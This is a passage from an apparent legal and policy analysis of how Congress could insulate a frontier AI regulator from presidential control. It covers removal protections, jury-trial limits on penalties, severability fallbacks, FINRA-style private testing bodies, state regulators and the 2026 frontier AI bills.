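*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) makes most of those challenges hard to win. The Court struck down the housing finance director's removal protection but refused to treat the agency's past actions as void, because the officials had been lawfully appointed and so had authority to act. A challenger can have an action undone only by showing that the removal protection caused harm. Justice Alito's hypothetical examples were a court order blocking a president's attempt to dismiss the director, and a president's public statement that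 he would dismiss the director if the statute allowed it.

Few companies can show this. Those with the best chance are probably the ones affected by decisions made in 2025 while dismissed commissioners were back at work under court orders. For example, the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission served for about 40 days between a trial judge's order reinstating them and the Supreme Court's stay of that order, while the president was still trying to remove them.

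A company that sues before the agency has decided anything may have less to prove, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit, which covers those states, did not require SpaceX to show that removal protections had changed how the labor board treated it. Judge Jacques Wiener, dissenting in part, thought this conflicted with the Supreme Court and three other appeals courts, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win*. The disagreement gives developers a reason to sue early, during a model's review, and in Texas.

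An agency can also repair an old decision by ratifying it, with officials who lack the invalid removal protection approving it again. In *Seila Law*, the CFPB argued that an acting director whom the president could dismiss at will had ratified its demand for documents. The Supreme Court left that question to the appeals court. Kathleen Kraninger, the director, who was by then removable at will, ratified the demand herself, and the appeals court upheld it on that basis later in 2020.

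Ratification can come too late. Navient (2020), a student loan company that the CFPB was suing, argued that no director could ratify the lawsuit after the deadline for bringing it had passed. It relied on a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court dismissed a Federal Election Commission appeal because the solicitor general had approved it after the filing deadline. *Collins* has weakened Navient's argument, because a decision that was never void does not need ratifying. But an agency that has to restart a case may still miss a deadline.

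For the example commission, the greater danger is that nobody ratifies the existing orders. Suppose a court strikes down the members' protection from removal and the president replaces three of them. If withdrawal orders needed a new vote to remain valid, the new members could end all of them by doing nothing. The statute should say that existing orders remain in force without ratification, but let the commission ratify them as a precaution.

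### Penalties and the right to a jury

A court can strike down a penalty that an agency imposes in its own proceedings even if the agency's commissioners hold office lawfully. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuit that English common-law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the penalties were meant to punish, as was typical of common-law remedies, and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

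On 4 June 2026, in a case about the FCC, the Court explained how to avoid the problem. The agency had ordered four telephone carriers to pay a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The justices upheld the procedure, eight to one, because the orders did not bind anyone. A carrier could refuse to pay, and would then owe nothing unless the Justice Department sued within five years and proved the case from scratch to a jury. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties from wages and tax refunds.

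The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) identifies three features a drafter could copy: no extra charge for refusing to pay, no interest before a court rules, and no use of an unpaid penalty against the company in other matters. Under the third, the example commission could not hold an unpaid penalty against a developer when reviewing its next model, though it could presumably still consider the conduct behind the penalty.

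Enforcing the law in federal court would make the commission more dependent on the Justice Department, which could decline to sue a developer the president favoured. Congress could let the commission bring its own cases, but the president could still dismiss the commissioners who voted to bring one. Another option, proposed by members of Congress, is to let a company choose between the agency's own hearing and a federal court. A company that chose the hearing would give up its jury voluntarily, and the Service thinks the FCC decision lends this approach some support.

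Some AI penalties might survive without these changes. The Court has allowed in-house penalties for breaking statutory duties that had no common-law equivalent, and a duty to submit a model for testing is a good example of such a duty. Lying to the commission about test results looks much more like common-law fraud. Since one case could easily involve both, using the FCC's method for all penalties is safer.

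### A withdrawal order goes to court

Suppose the example commission's testers find that a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a nerve agent. Four members vote to order the model off the market within ten days and to fine the developer $40 million for concealing earlier results. The developer sues in Texas. The statute protects members from removal without cause, funds the commission through a levy, makes the commission's penalties binding immediately, and has a severability clause.

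The developer would almost certainly win its claim about job protection. The Justice Department would probably not defend the protection, just as the labor board did not defend its own. But winning would do little for the developer, because the judge would most likely sever the protection, leaving the members removable at will, and apply *Collins* to the order. Under *Collins*, the developer would have to show that the president wanted to dismiss some of the four and that the statute stopped him.

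A developer with allies in the White House has the best chance of showing that the removal protection kept the members in office, because the president may have complained publicly about their vote. But after *Slaughter*, a president knows that the protection does not bind him, so if he left the members in place, it is hard to say that the statute was the reason.

The challenge to the levy should fail if the statute names the source and purpose of the money and limits the levy to the cost of the listed work. The Supreme Court decided its funding cases recently, in 2024 and 2025, by majorities of seven and six. But if the challenge succeeded, it would do more damage than the first. When the Fifth Circuit rejected the CFPB's funding in 2022, it also threw out the rule that the money had paid for, and the same reasoning would apply to almost everything the example commission had done.

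The penalty claim should succeed, because the statute makes the $40 million payable at once and the charge resembles fraud. The government could still sue for the money before a jury, if Congress has authorized such a suit and the deadline has not passed. The withdrawal order would survive this claim because it is closer to an injunction than to a fine, and courts of equity issued injunctions without juries.

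The order would therefore probably stand at the end of the case, but the developer may care more about what happens in the meantime. Filing a lawsuit does not normally suspend an agency's order, so the developer would have to ask the judge for a stay, showing that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot later repair. Lost sales could count as such harm, since a company usually cannot recover damages from the government for an unlawful order. The judge would also consider the public interest, and evidence about a nerve agent would weigh heavily.

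A judge could treat the first claim, which the developer is sure to win, as proof that the developer will probably defeat the order. In Findhelp's case, almost two years passed between the first injunction and the final ruling. A stay that long would outlast the commercial life of most frontier models, so it would decide the matter regardless of the final ruling.

Congress can reduce this risk by sending every challenge to one appeals court, such as the D.C. Circuit, and requiring a decision within 90 days. The statute should say expressly that this covers constitutional claims, because in *Axon v. FTC* (2023) the Supreme Court let companies take such claims straight to trial courts when the statutes sending other challenges to appeals courts had not clearly included them. The statute could also bar a stay unless the developer is likely to win on a ground that would cancel the order itself.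 A court might read that limit narrowly, but it would still direct the judge to consider whether the developer's argument could undo the order.

### Writing the fallback in advance

The severability clause should state the order in which protections lose effect, as well as saying that the rest of the act survives, so that no judge has to choose between layers of protection as Mazzant did. For instance, if a court rules that the laboratory head and the commissioners can't both be protected from removal, the clause could say that the commissioners lose their protection first.

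Judges cannot supply a replacement for what they strike down. Roberts wrote in *Seila Law* that courts may disregard an invalid provision but may not create offices or terms. Congress has to write any substitute itself, as it did in the 1985 deficit law, whose backup procedure took over after *Bowsher*. The fallbacks for the example commission and a separate fact-finding body might look like this:

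| Part a court strikes down | What takes its place |
|---|---|
| Commissioners' protection | Members serve at will; voting rules and existing orders stay in force |
| Protection of the fact-finding body's head | The body moves to the legislative branch, and congressional leaders appoint the head |
| Levy on developers | The Treasury transfers the same amount from general funds |
| Binding in-house penalty | The government sues and proves its case to a jury |
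| Cap on members from one party | Technical qualifications alone decide who is eligible |

The Treasury transfer must be a standing appropriation. If the act only authorized a later appropriation, the commission would have no money until Congress passed one.

The trigger for the substitute design needs as much care as the design itself. If any adverse ruling were enough, a single trial judge could move the testing office into the legislative branch while another judge was upholding the original design. A better trigger is a decision by the Supreme Court, or by an appeals court once the time for further appeal has passed. But a president can dismiss a protected official first and litigate later, as happened throughout 2025, so the official could be out of office long before a final ruling. The statute could let the deputy head run the fact-finding body in the meantime and bar the president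 from naming an acting head.

Congress could also include an inseverability clause, under which a power ends if a court strikes down the safeguard attached to it. This would answer Gorsuch's worry that presidents inherit powers Congress granted on other terms. Courts would probably honour such a clause, since they treat Congress's words as the best evidence of what it wanted.

If an inseverability clause made the whole statute depend on the commissioners' job protection, the first developer to sue would win on the protection and end pre-release review for everyone. Tying the clause to the four-vote rule for withdrawal orders makes more sense, because that rule is likely to survive. If a court did strike the rule down, the withdrawal power would lapse before three members loyal to the president could use it against a company the president disliked.

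Supporters of strong AI rules would want the severability clause and the fallbacks, and would probably resist any clause that ends powers. A president who wants to direct the commission would be content with a plain severability clause, because if a court struck down the removal protection, the commission would keep its powers and he could control it. Developers might disagree with each other. A company that expects to be out of favour has good reason to want the withdrawal power to lapse, while one that wants a single federal standard may prefer a commission that survives in any form. Opponents of regulation would want the power-ending clause to cover as much as possible, and a sympathetic Justice Department could help them by declining to defend the removal protection in court.

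A clause ending the withdrawal power would be less dangerous if it took effect after a delay. In *Buckley* (1976) the Supreme Court let the Federal Election Commission's past acts stand and suspended its ruling for 30 days so that Congress could rebuild the agency. Congress missed the deadline even after the Court extended it, and the commission went without its main powers for several weeks. The clause should therefore allow at least a year before the withdrawal power ends, and existing orders should remain in force after that.

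## Giving the work to private bodies or to the states

After *Slaughter*, several writers on AI policy proposed that the government keep the formal decisions but leave the technical judgments behind them to organizations whose leaders the president does not appoint. Most of these writers meant private bodies, but a state regulator also fits the description.

### How FINRA works

Most proposals for a private regulator are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the SEC. It is a nonprofit corporation, and almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join. Congress authorized such bodies in 1938 and later used the model for futures trading, the electricity grid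 and horse racing.

Member firms pay for FINRA through fees, so it needs no appropriation. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Neither the president nor the SEC appoints any of the governors.

The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. It can also enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors or cancel its registration, according to *Off to the Races*, an account by the law firm FBT Gibbons of litigation over a similar body. But under the securities laws the SEC can remove a director only after a hearing, and only for serious failings such as willfully abusing authority or failing without excuse to enforce the rules.

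Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, is an example of how FINRA disciplines firms. In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' money. A FINRA hearing panel barred the firm from the industry in March 2022 and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. FINRA's own appeals body, the National Adjudicatory Council, later upheld part of that ruling and expelled the firm (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). A firm that loses before the council can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

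### The AI versions of 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He did not say which agency would supervise it, who would choose its board, or who would prevail if the body and its supervisor disagreed.

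Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet reviewed it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). The plan was partly a response to developers' complaints about the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June. It would also give Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks a role in setting the standards. The report did not make clear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

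Thomas has published the most detailed design. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Staff would audit developers and test their models, including those used only internally. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

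Thomas would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. He accepts that any supervisor will follow the president's party, so he chose CAISI for its expertise and relies on the private board for independence.

A different proposal would have government license several competing private bodies, called verification organizations, to check whether AI developers meet safety requirements. Unlike FINRA, these organizations would not write binding rules or punish anyone.

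### The argument for private testers

Before 2026, the usual reasons for using private testers were speed and pay. An agency may take years to write a rule, and it pays civil service salaries, while Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory exempt an agency from the limits on rulemaking and pay, but points out that it has never given one agency both exemptions.

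Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, adds political insulation to these reasons. He cites two government actions against Anthropic. In February 2026, after the company refused certain contract terms, the defense secretary designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the designation. In June, an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. By the company's account, the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

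Wilf-Townsend argues that a president would interfere with private testers less often than with an agency, though he does not claim that they would be fully independent and thinks they should not be. An agency head takes instructions every day, but a private auditor faces the government only when its licence or contract comes up for renewal. If the law required a formal process to end a contract, no official could dismiss the auditor just by sending a letter. Independent test results would also help outsiders judge the government's account of a dangerous model.

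This would not have prevented the two episodes he describes. The defense and commerce secretaries used powers over procurement and exports, and they would still have those powers if private auditors tested every model. Wilf-Townsend accepts that national security reviews have to stay with the government. He argues, plausibly, that a routine testing system would leave less room for improvised orders, but a president who wanted to punish a company could still issue one.

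Freedman, the head of Fathom, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend in court. His plan would separate fact-finding from political decisions. Verification organizations would only measure models against thresholds that Congress or a regulator sets, much as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories work, and would exercise no government power. Competition would push them to improve, and any that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

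The last step is a weakness in his plan, because someone in government has to decide whether a tester has lost its independence. If the Commerce Department decides, a president could have it cancel the accreditation of a tester that keeps finding problems with a favoured company's models. A fixed accreditation term, a written list of grounds for ending it early and a right to keep testing until a court rules would make this much harder. Congress probably could not give those protections to the example commission's members, but it often attaches similar ones to private licences.

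### What the courts allow

The federal government may not hand unsupervised power to a private body. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces this principle to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that bound smaller coal companies to wage and hour agreements the largest producers had negotiated. In 1940 it upheld a later version, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

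The Court applied the same reasoning in the 2025 telecommunications case. A private company estimates the costs of the subsidy fund, and the FCC then sets the carriers' contributions. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that a private body may make recommendations as long as they cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". A private AI body can therefore draft rules, provided the supervisor has to approve them.

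In 2020 Congress recognized the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. Five of its nine governors come from outside the industry. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down its rulemaking power because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power, copying the SEC's authority over FINRA, and all three appeals courts that have since considered the rulemaking system have upheld it. Courts still disagree about how far a private body may go in enforcing rules.

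The remaining dispute is over investigations and penalties. The Authority can open an investigation, fine a trainer and sue in federal court without asking the FTC. An FTC judge and then the commissioners can review a penalty from scratch, but it takes effect immediately unless one of them suspends it. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky and three nearby states, upheld this arrangement. It reasoned that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before bringing a case. The challengers had also attacked the whole system in the abstract, so they had to show that no use of it could be valid.

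In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026) again held the enforcement system unconstitutional, concluding that the 2025 telecommunications ruling did not change its earlier analysis. In its view, reviewing a penalty afterward does not put the FTC in charge, especially since someone facing a penalty may settle first. The court contrasted this with the SEC's stronger powers over FINRA, including the power to remove directors. It has suspended its ruling while the losing side seeks Supreme Court review.

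The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends the Authority with the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority reviews a video of the race and penalizes the jockey, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority's decision is in effect a recommendation. That reasoning works for a video, but an FTC commissioner could not repeat weeks of tests on a frontier model, so the supervisor would depend much more on what the private body told it.

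The government, the Authority and the losing side in the Sixth Circuit have all asked the Supreme Court to take the question, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026. A drafter can satisfy the stricter court now by requiring the supervisor to approve charges before the private body files them and penalties before they take effect. But the government defends the Authority on the ground that the FTC controls it thoroughly, and the more control a drafter gives the supervisor, the more the private body depends on officials whom the president can dismiss.

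The Alpine litigation adds a limit on the most severe penalties. Alpine sued FINRA in October 2022, and in April 2023 FINRA started a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm for violating an earlier order more than 35,000 times. The D.C. Circuit ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine through this proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules to comply. A private AI body's order to take a model off the market could similarly end much of a developer's business, so it would be safest for the supervisor to confirm such an order before it takes effect.

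The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition without defending FINRA's structure, arguing only that the case was a poor one for deciding the question. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, a federal trial judge in Washington, dismissed the remaining claims. She held that FINRA is a private body and "is subordinate to the SEC". She also said that Alpine's jury-trial claim belonged directly in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

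FINRA's critics also argue that it does a government agency's work without properly appointed officers. Frank-Holzner (2025) argues that FINRA's adjudicators exercise the kind of "significant authority" that the Constitution reserves for officers of the United States, without having been appointed as officers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, has made the argument in the D.C. Circuit case *Kielczewski v. SEC* and also applies it to the AI proposals, concluding that "the presidency can't be privatized".

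Howell's answer works only if the body really is private. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government even though its statute called it a private corporation. The Court's reasons were that Congress had created Amtrak for public purposes and that the government appointed most of its directors. The audit board in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) was also formally a nonprofit corporation, but Congress had created it and the SEC appointed its members, and both sides accepted that it was part of the government. If a court treated an AI body the same way, the government would have to appoint its leaders as officers, and the president or his appointees could probably dismiss them.

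A statute giving this work to a private AI body could therefore fail in two ways. The law is an invalid delegation to private parties if the supervisor has too little control over the body's decisions, and the body may be a federal agency if the government has too much control over its board. FINRA avoids both problems because the SEC controls its rules and penalties without choosing its governors. Some of Thomas's suggestions, such as naming the first independent governors in the statute, would make an AI body look more like the audit board. It would be safer for the developers to set up a nonprofit corporation themselves, with an independent majority on its board, and for Congress then to recognize it, as it did with the horse racing body.

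Thomas's rule that only the board can remove a governor is also risky, since the Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove directors in FINRA's favour. Giving the supervisor of an AI body the SEC's version of that power would reduce the body's independence only slightly. A governor whom the supervisor could remove only for serious misconduct, after a hearing, would have about as much protection as FTC commissioners had before *Slaughter*. If the supervisor had that power and also had to approve every rule and penalty, the courts would probably uphold a FINRA-style AI body.

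### A removable supervisor and an industry that pays

Suppose the example commission supervised a private testing body that refused to clear a well-connected company's model, and the company appealed to the commission. If the president had already replaced three of the commission's members, the new members could reverse the decision. But the test results would still exist, and if the statute let the private body publish them without the commission's permission, the new members would have to explain publicly why they had overruled the body.

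A hostile supervisor could also refuse to approve the private body's rules, or delay them indefinitely, before any model comes up for review. The horse racing law limits refusals because the FTC must approve any rule consistent with the statute and the FTC's own rules. The securities laws limit delay because a FINRA rule takes effect if the SEC does not act on it by a deadline. A court might doubt that inaction counts as the agency's approval, but the supervisor would at least have had the chance to object.

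The courts now expect the supervisor to be able to rewrite rules as well, and this power is harder to contain. Thomas would limit it to listed subjects and require public comment, written reasons and court review. He would also let the supervisor issue its own rule when the private body ignored a request for one. A president could use that power to replace a demanding test with a weak one. The required procedures would slow him down, but a court would probably uphold a weak test that came with a plausible explanation.

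Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor would also approve the private body's budget. As the CFPB's experience with Vought showed, the supervisor could use that power to close the body down. Thomas would have the statute set a minimum and a maximum for the industry's payments, as a percentage of spending on computing power. The minimum would prevent the supervisor from underfunding the body, provided the supervisor also had to let it spend the money.

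A private verifier may also go easy on the company that pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors who checked factories' pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported less pollution than there was. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a common pool and monitored more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Wilf-Townsend cites the study as a warning about the proposal he favours. Because the changes were made together, the study does not prove that any one of them would be enough, but a drafter can copy them all. A frontier developer should pay into a pool and accept whichever verification organization the government assigns it at random.

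Random assignment would also weaken the competition that Freedman relies on, since a better tester would not win more customers. The government could instead give more assignments to testers whose past findings had held up. Whoever scored the testers would then have some influence over them, and in a federal scheme the president could dismiss that official.

Thomas would collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would pay a large share directly. This would reduce developers' influence less than it seems to, because some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build frontier models or invest in companies that do.

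The horse racing Authority's experience shows how much trouble a regulator's largest payers can cause. Its original fee formula charged more for races with larger prizes. Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal judge found the formula arbitrary. The Authority now charges for each horse that starts a race. In September the company asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). That request may be well founded, but a frontier developer could make the same request to a supervising agency just after the developer's allies in the White House had replaced the agency's members.

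An independent majority on the board helps with some of these problems. But Nguyen and colleagues raise a concern about what they call "composition drift" at FINRA. The public governors' conflicts of interest can change over time, and the board's priorities may move away from the public's even though the seats stay formally balanced. This could happen quickly with frontier AI, since many people who understand the technology hold shares in developers or expect to work for one.

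### State regulators

The president cannot dismiss state officials, and state laws do not need federal approval to take effect. State laws already cover the companies that a federal regulator would oversee.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. In both states, voters elect the attorney general, while the governor appoints the head of the other agency.

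Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Wilf-Townsend. Connecticut has created a pilot program in which state-approved verification organizations assess AI systems. A verification organization licensed by a state has a legal advantage over one licensed federally, because the rules on appointing federal officers and delegating federal power do not apply to it and no federal official can cancel its licence. It would still have to satisfy the state's constitution, and the Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give companies due process.

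State officials also face political pressure. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill that several developers had opposed. These companies have influence in Sacramento that they would not have in most other capitals, because they are based in California and pay taxes there. Current laws in California and New York also give officials much narrower powers than the example commission would have. Neither law lets an official test every frontier model before release or order one withdrawn.

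The largest weakness of relying on states is that Congress can preempt them. It can override state laws that conflict with a federal statute, or bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the reconciliation bill. The moratorium could return as part of a bargain over a federal regulator, because developers want uniform rules. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all prefer a national system to a patchwork of state ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

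There is some reason to replace state AI laws with one federal regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, rewrote it in 2026 and separately added rules for conversational AI. A company selling there had to follow each change, and fifty different approval systems for the same model would be worse. But a drafter worried about presidential control would lose the only enforcers the president cannot replace if one federal regulator displaced every state law.

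A president has fewer ways to displace state law without Congress. The December 2025 order that led to the FTC's preemption statement also told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. But an executive order cannot override a state law on its own, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

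Congress could make preemption depend on the federal regulator's performance. For the example commission, the preemption clause could displace state testing requirements only for a model whose federal test results the commission had published within 90 days of submission. If a president emptied the commission, it would stop publishing results and the state requirements would apply again. Developers would therefore have a reason to want the commission to keep working. The trigger has to be a plain fact such as a publication date, because a clause that depended on whether the commission was "adequately" enforcing the law would lead to years of litigation. A state would also need to keep its testing arrangements ready, and it may be reluctant to pay for them while they are not in use.

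Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal AI statute, as it did with much of the 2010 consumer finance law. A state could then sue a favoured developer if the Justice Department declined to. This option is more vulnerable to legal challenge after *Slaughter*. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court objected to a gun law partly because it left state officers to carry out a federal program without meaningful presidential control. That law forced states to act, so a law that only allows them to sue is easier to defend. But a developer would still have a serious argument that the executive power to sue over federal law belongs to the president. That argument does not apply when states enforce their own laws.

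### Comparing the options

The table compares the example commission with the alternatives. The entries for the private bodies apply if the drafter makes the safer choices described above.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can shut it down | Access to classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example commission | The president, with Senate consent | Developers, through a levy | Congress; a president can paralyse it by dismissing members | Yes, on terms the president sets |
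| FINRA-style body | Its member firms and its own board | The industry, through compulsory fees | Congress; the supervisor, by deregistering it | Only for staff the executive branch clears |
| Federally licensed verification organizations | Their own boards | Developers, through a common pool | Congress; the licensing agency, one licence at a time | Only for staff the executive branch clears |
| State regulator | Voters or the governor | The state | The state legislature; Congress, by preemption | Seldom, and only with federal clearance |

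A president has the least control over a state regulator and the most over the commission. He could remove a single FINRA-style body with one deregistration, but he would have to end the licences of several verification organizations one by one, and each case would produce its own record and perhaps its own lawsuit.

Every alternative to a federal agency is weak where classified information is involved. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a military network may produce findings that the government classifies. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced a national security asset, and that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. They propose that a small group in the intelligence community with security clearances help design the tests but not write them. Results would be divided into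 public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details.

The executive branch grants and can withdraw security clearances, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to second-guess those decisions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. A president could do the same to a private testing body, and its cleared staff would immediately lose access to the classified tests, whatever protections its charter gave its board.

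A drafter can reduce the damage by making sure that the private body can do most of its work without classified information. It could run its own unclassified tests of models' cyberattack and weapons skills and keep the most dangerous details in a confidential annex. Developers can now refuse to give it access to their models, so the statute should also require them to. The body could then keep working after a president had cut off its clearances, although it might miss dangers that only the intelligence agencies knew to look for.

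## Checking the 2026 frontier AI bills against these tests

Members of Congress put forward three main proposals for a frontier AI regulator in the second half of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the latest versions for the newsletter Transformer. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than create a commission, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. A cabinet department has no equivalent of the voting rules, party caps and staggered terms that would slow a president down at the example commission, so any insulation from the president has to come from the funding, the testers, the deadlines, the courts and the states.

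The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version ahead of the full text (Targeted News Service). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

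The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control while President Trump can still veto bills.

### What each bill would create

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license the private verification organizations that check developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organization for continuous assessment.

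The Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will, and Congress would gain little by adding removal protection, because an officer who writes binding rules falls outside the *Morrison* exception. A department head can appoint only inferior officers, so a bill that freed the Under Secretary from the Secretary's direction would also have to require presidential nomination and a Senate vote.

The MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also rely on verification organizations. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted Congress to require them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

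The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the department's existing testing office, could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow.

In the table, "open" means that neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act settles the point. The FRONTIER column is based on the July text except where it mentions the revision.

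| Question | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the regulator sit? | Under Secretary for AI Security, Commerce Department | New regulator, Commerce Department | CAISI and the Secretary, Commerce Department |
| Who heads it? | An appointee of the Secretary, with no Senate vote | Open | Open; the Secretary holds the blocking power |
| How can that person be dismissed? | By the Secretary, at will | Open, but protection would be unlikely to survive in court | At will, in the Secretary's case |
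| Who pays for it? | No appropriation; very limited fees | Open | Open |
| What can it block? | Development, release or internal use, by emergency orders that expire after 45 or 90 days | Any release it has not approved | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency halts |
| Who verifies? | Private organizations that developers retain and the Under Secretary licenses | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
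| What could a court enforce? | Three sets of rules due within 180 days; limits on emergency orders | The need for approval; any deadline for deciding is open | Government standards, but most measures start after 18 months |
| What happens to state laws? | July text displaced new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports; the revision keeps stronger state laws | Stronger state laws stay | Stronger state laws stay |

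If a bill names no funding source, the regulator would depend on the Commerce Department's annual appropriation, the kind of funding that protects a regulator's independence least.

Who chooses the verifier affects independence from the industry as well as from the president. Under the July FRONTIER text, a very large developer hires its own verification organization, the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat too lenient. To address this, the bill would require the Comptroller General to report each year on whether these organizations remain independent of the AI industry. The Comptroller General works for Congress and would only report, so *Bowsher* is no obstacle and the president has no say in the findings. But the report would come after the fact and would not change who chooses the verifier.

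The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers, arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet. It says licensing would attract investment and talent to a field that now depends on a few small groups with whatever access they can negotiate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for a federal release gate, suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private ones because there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that such a gate works only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

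Both arguments have merit, but the institute's warning matters more for insulating the regulator from the president. If the government does the testing, a president can let the testers leave and so weaken a standard without changing its text.

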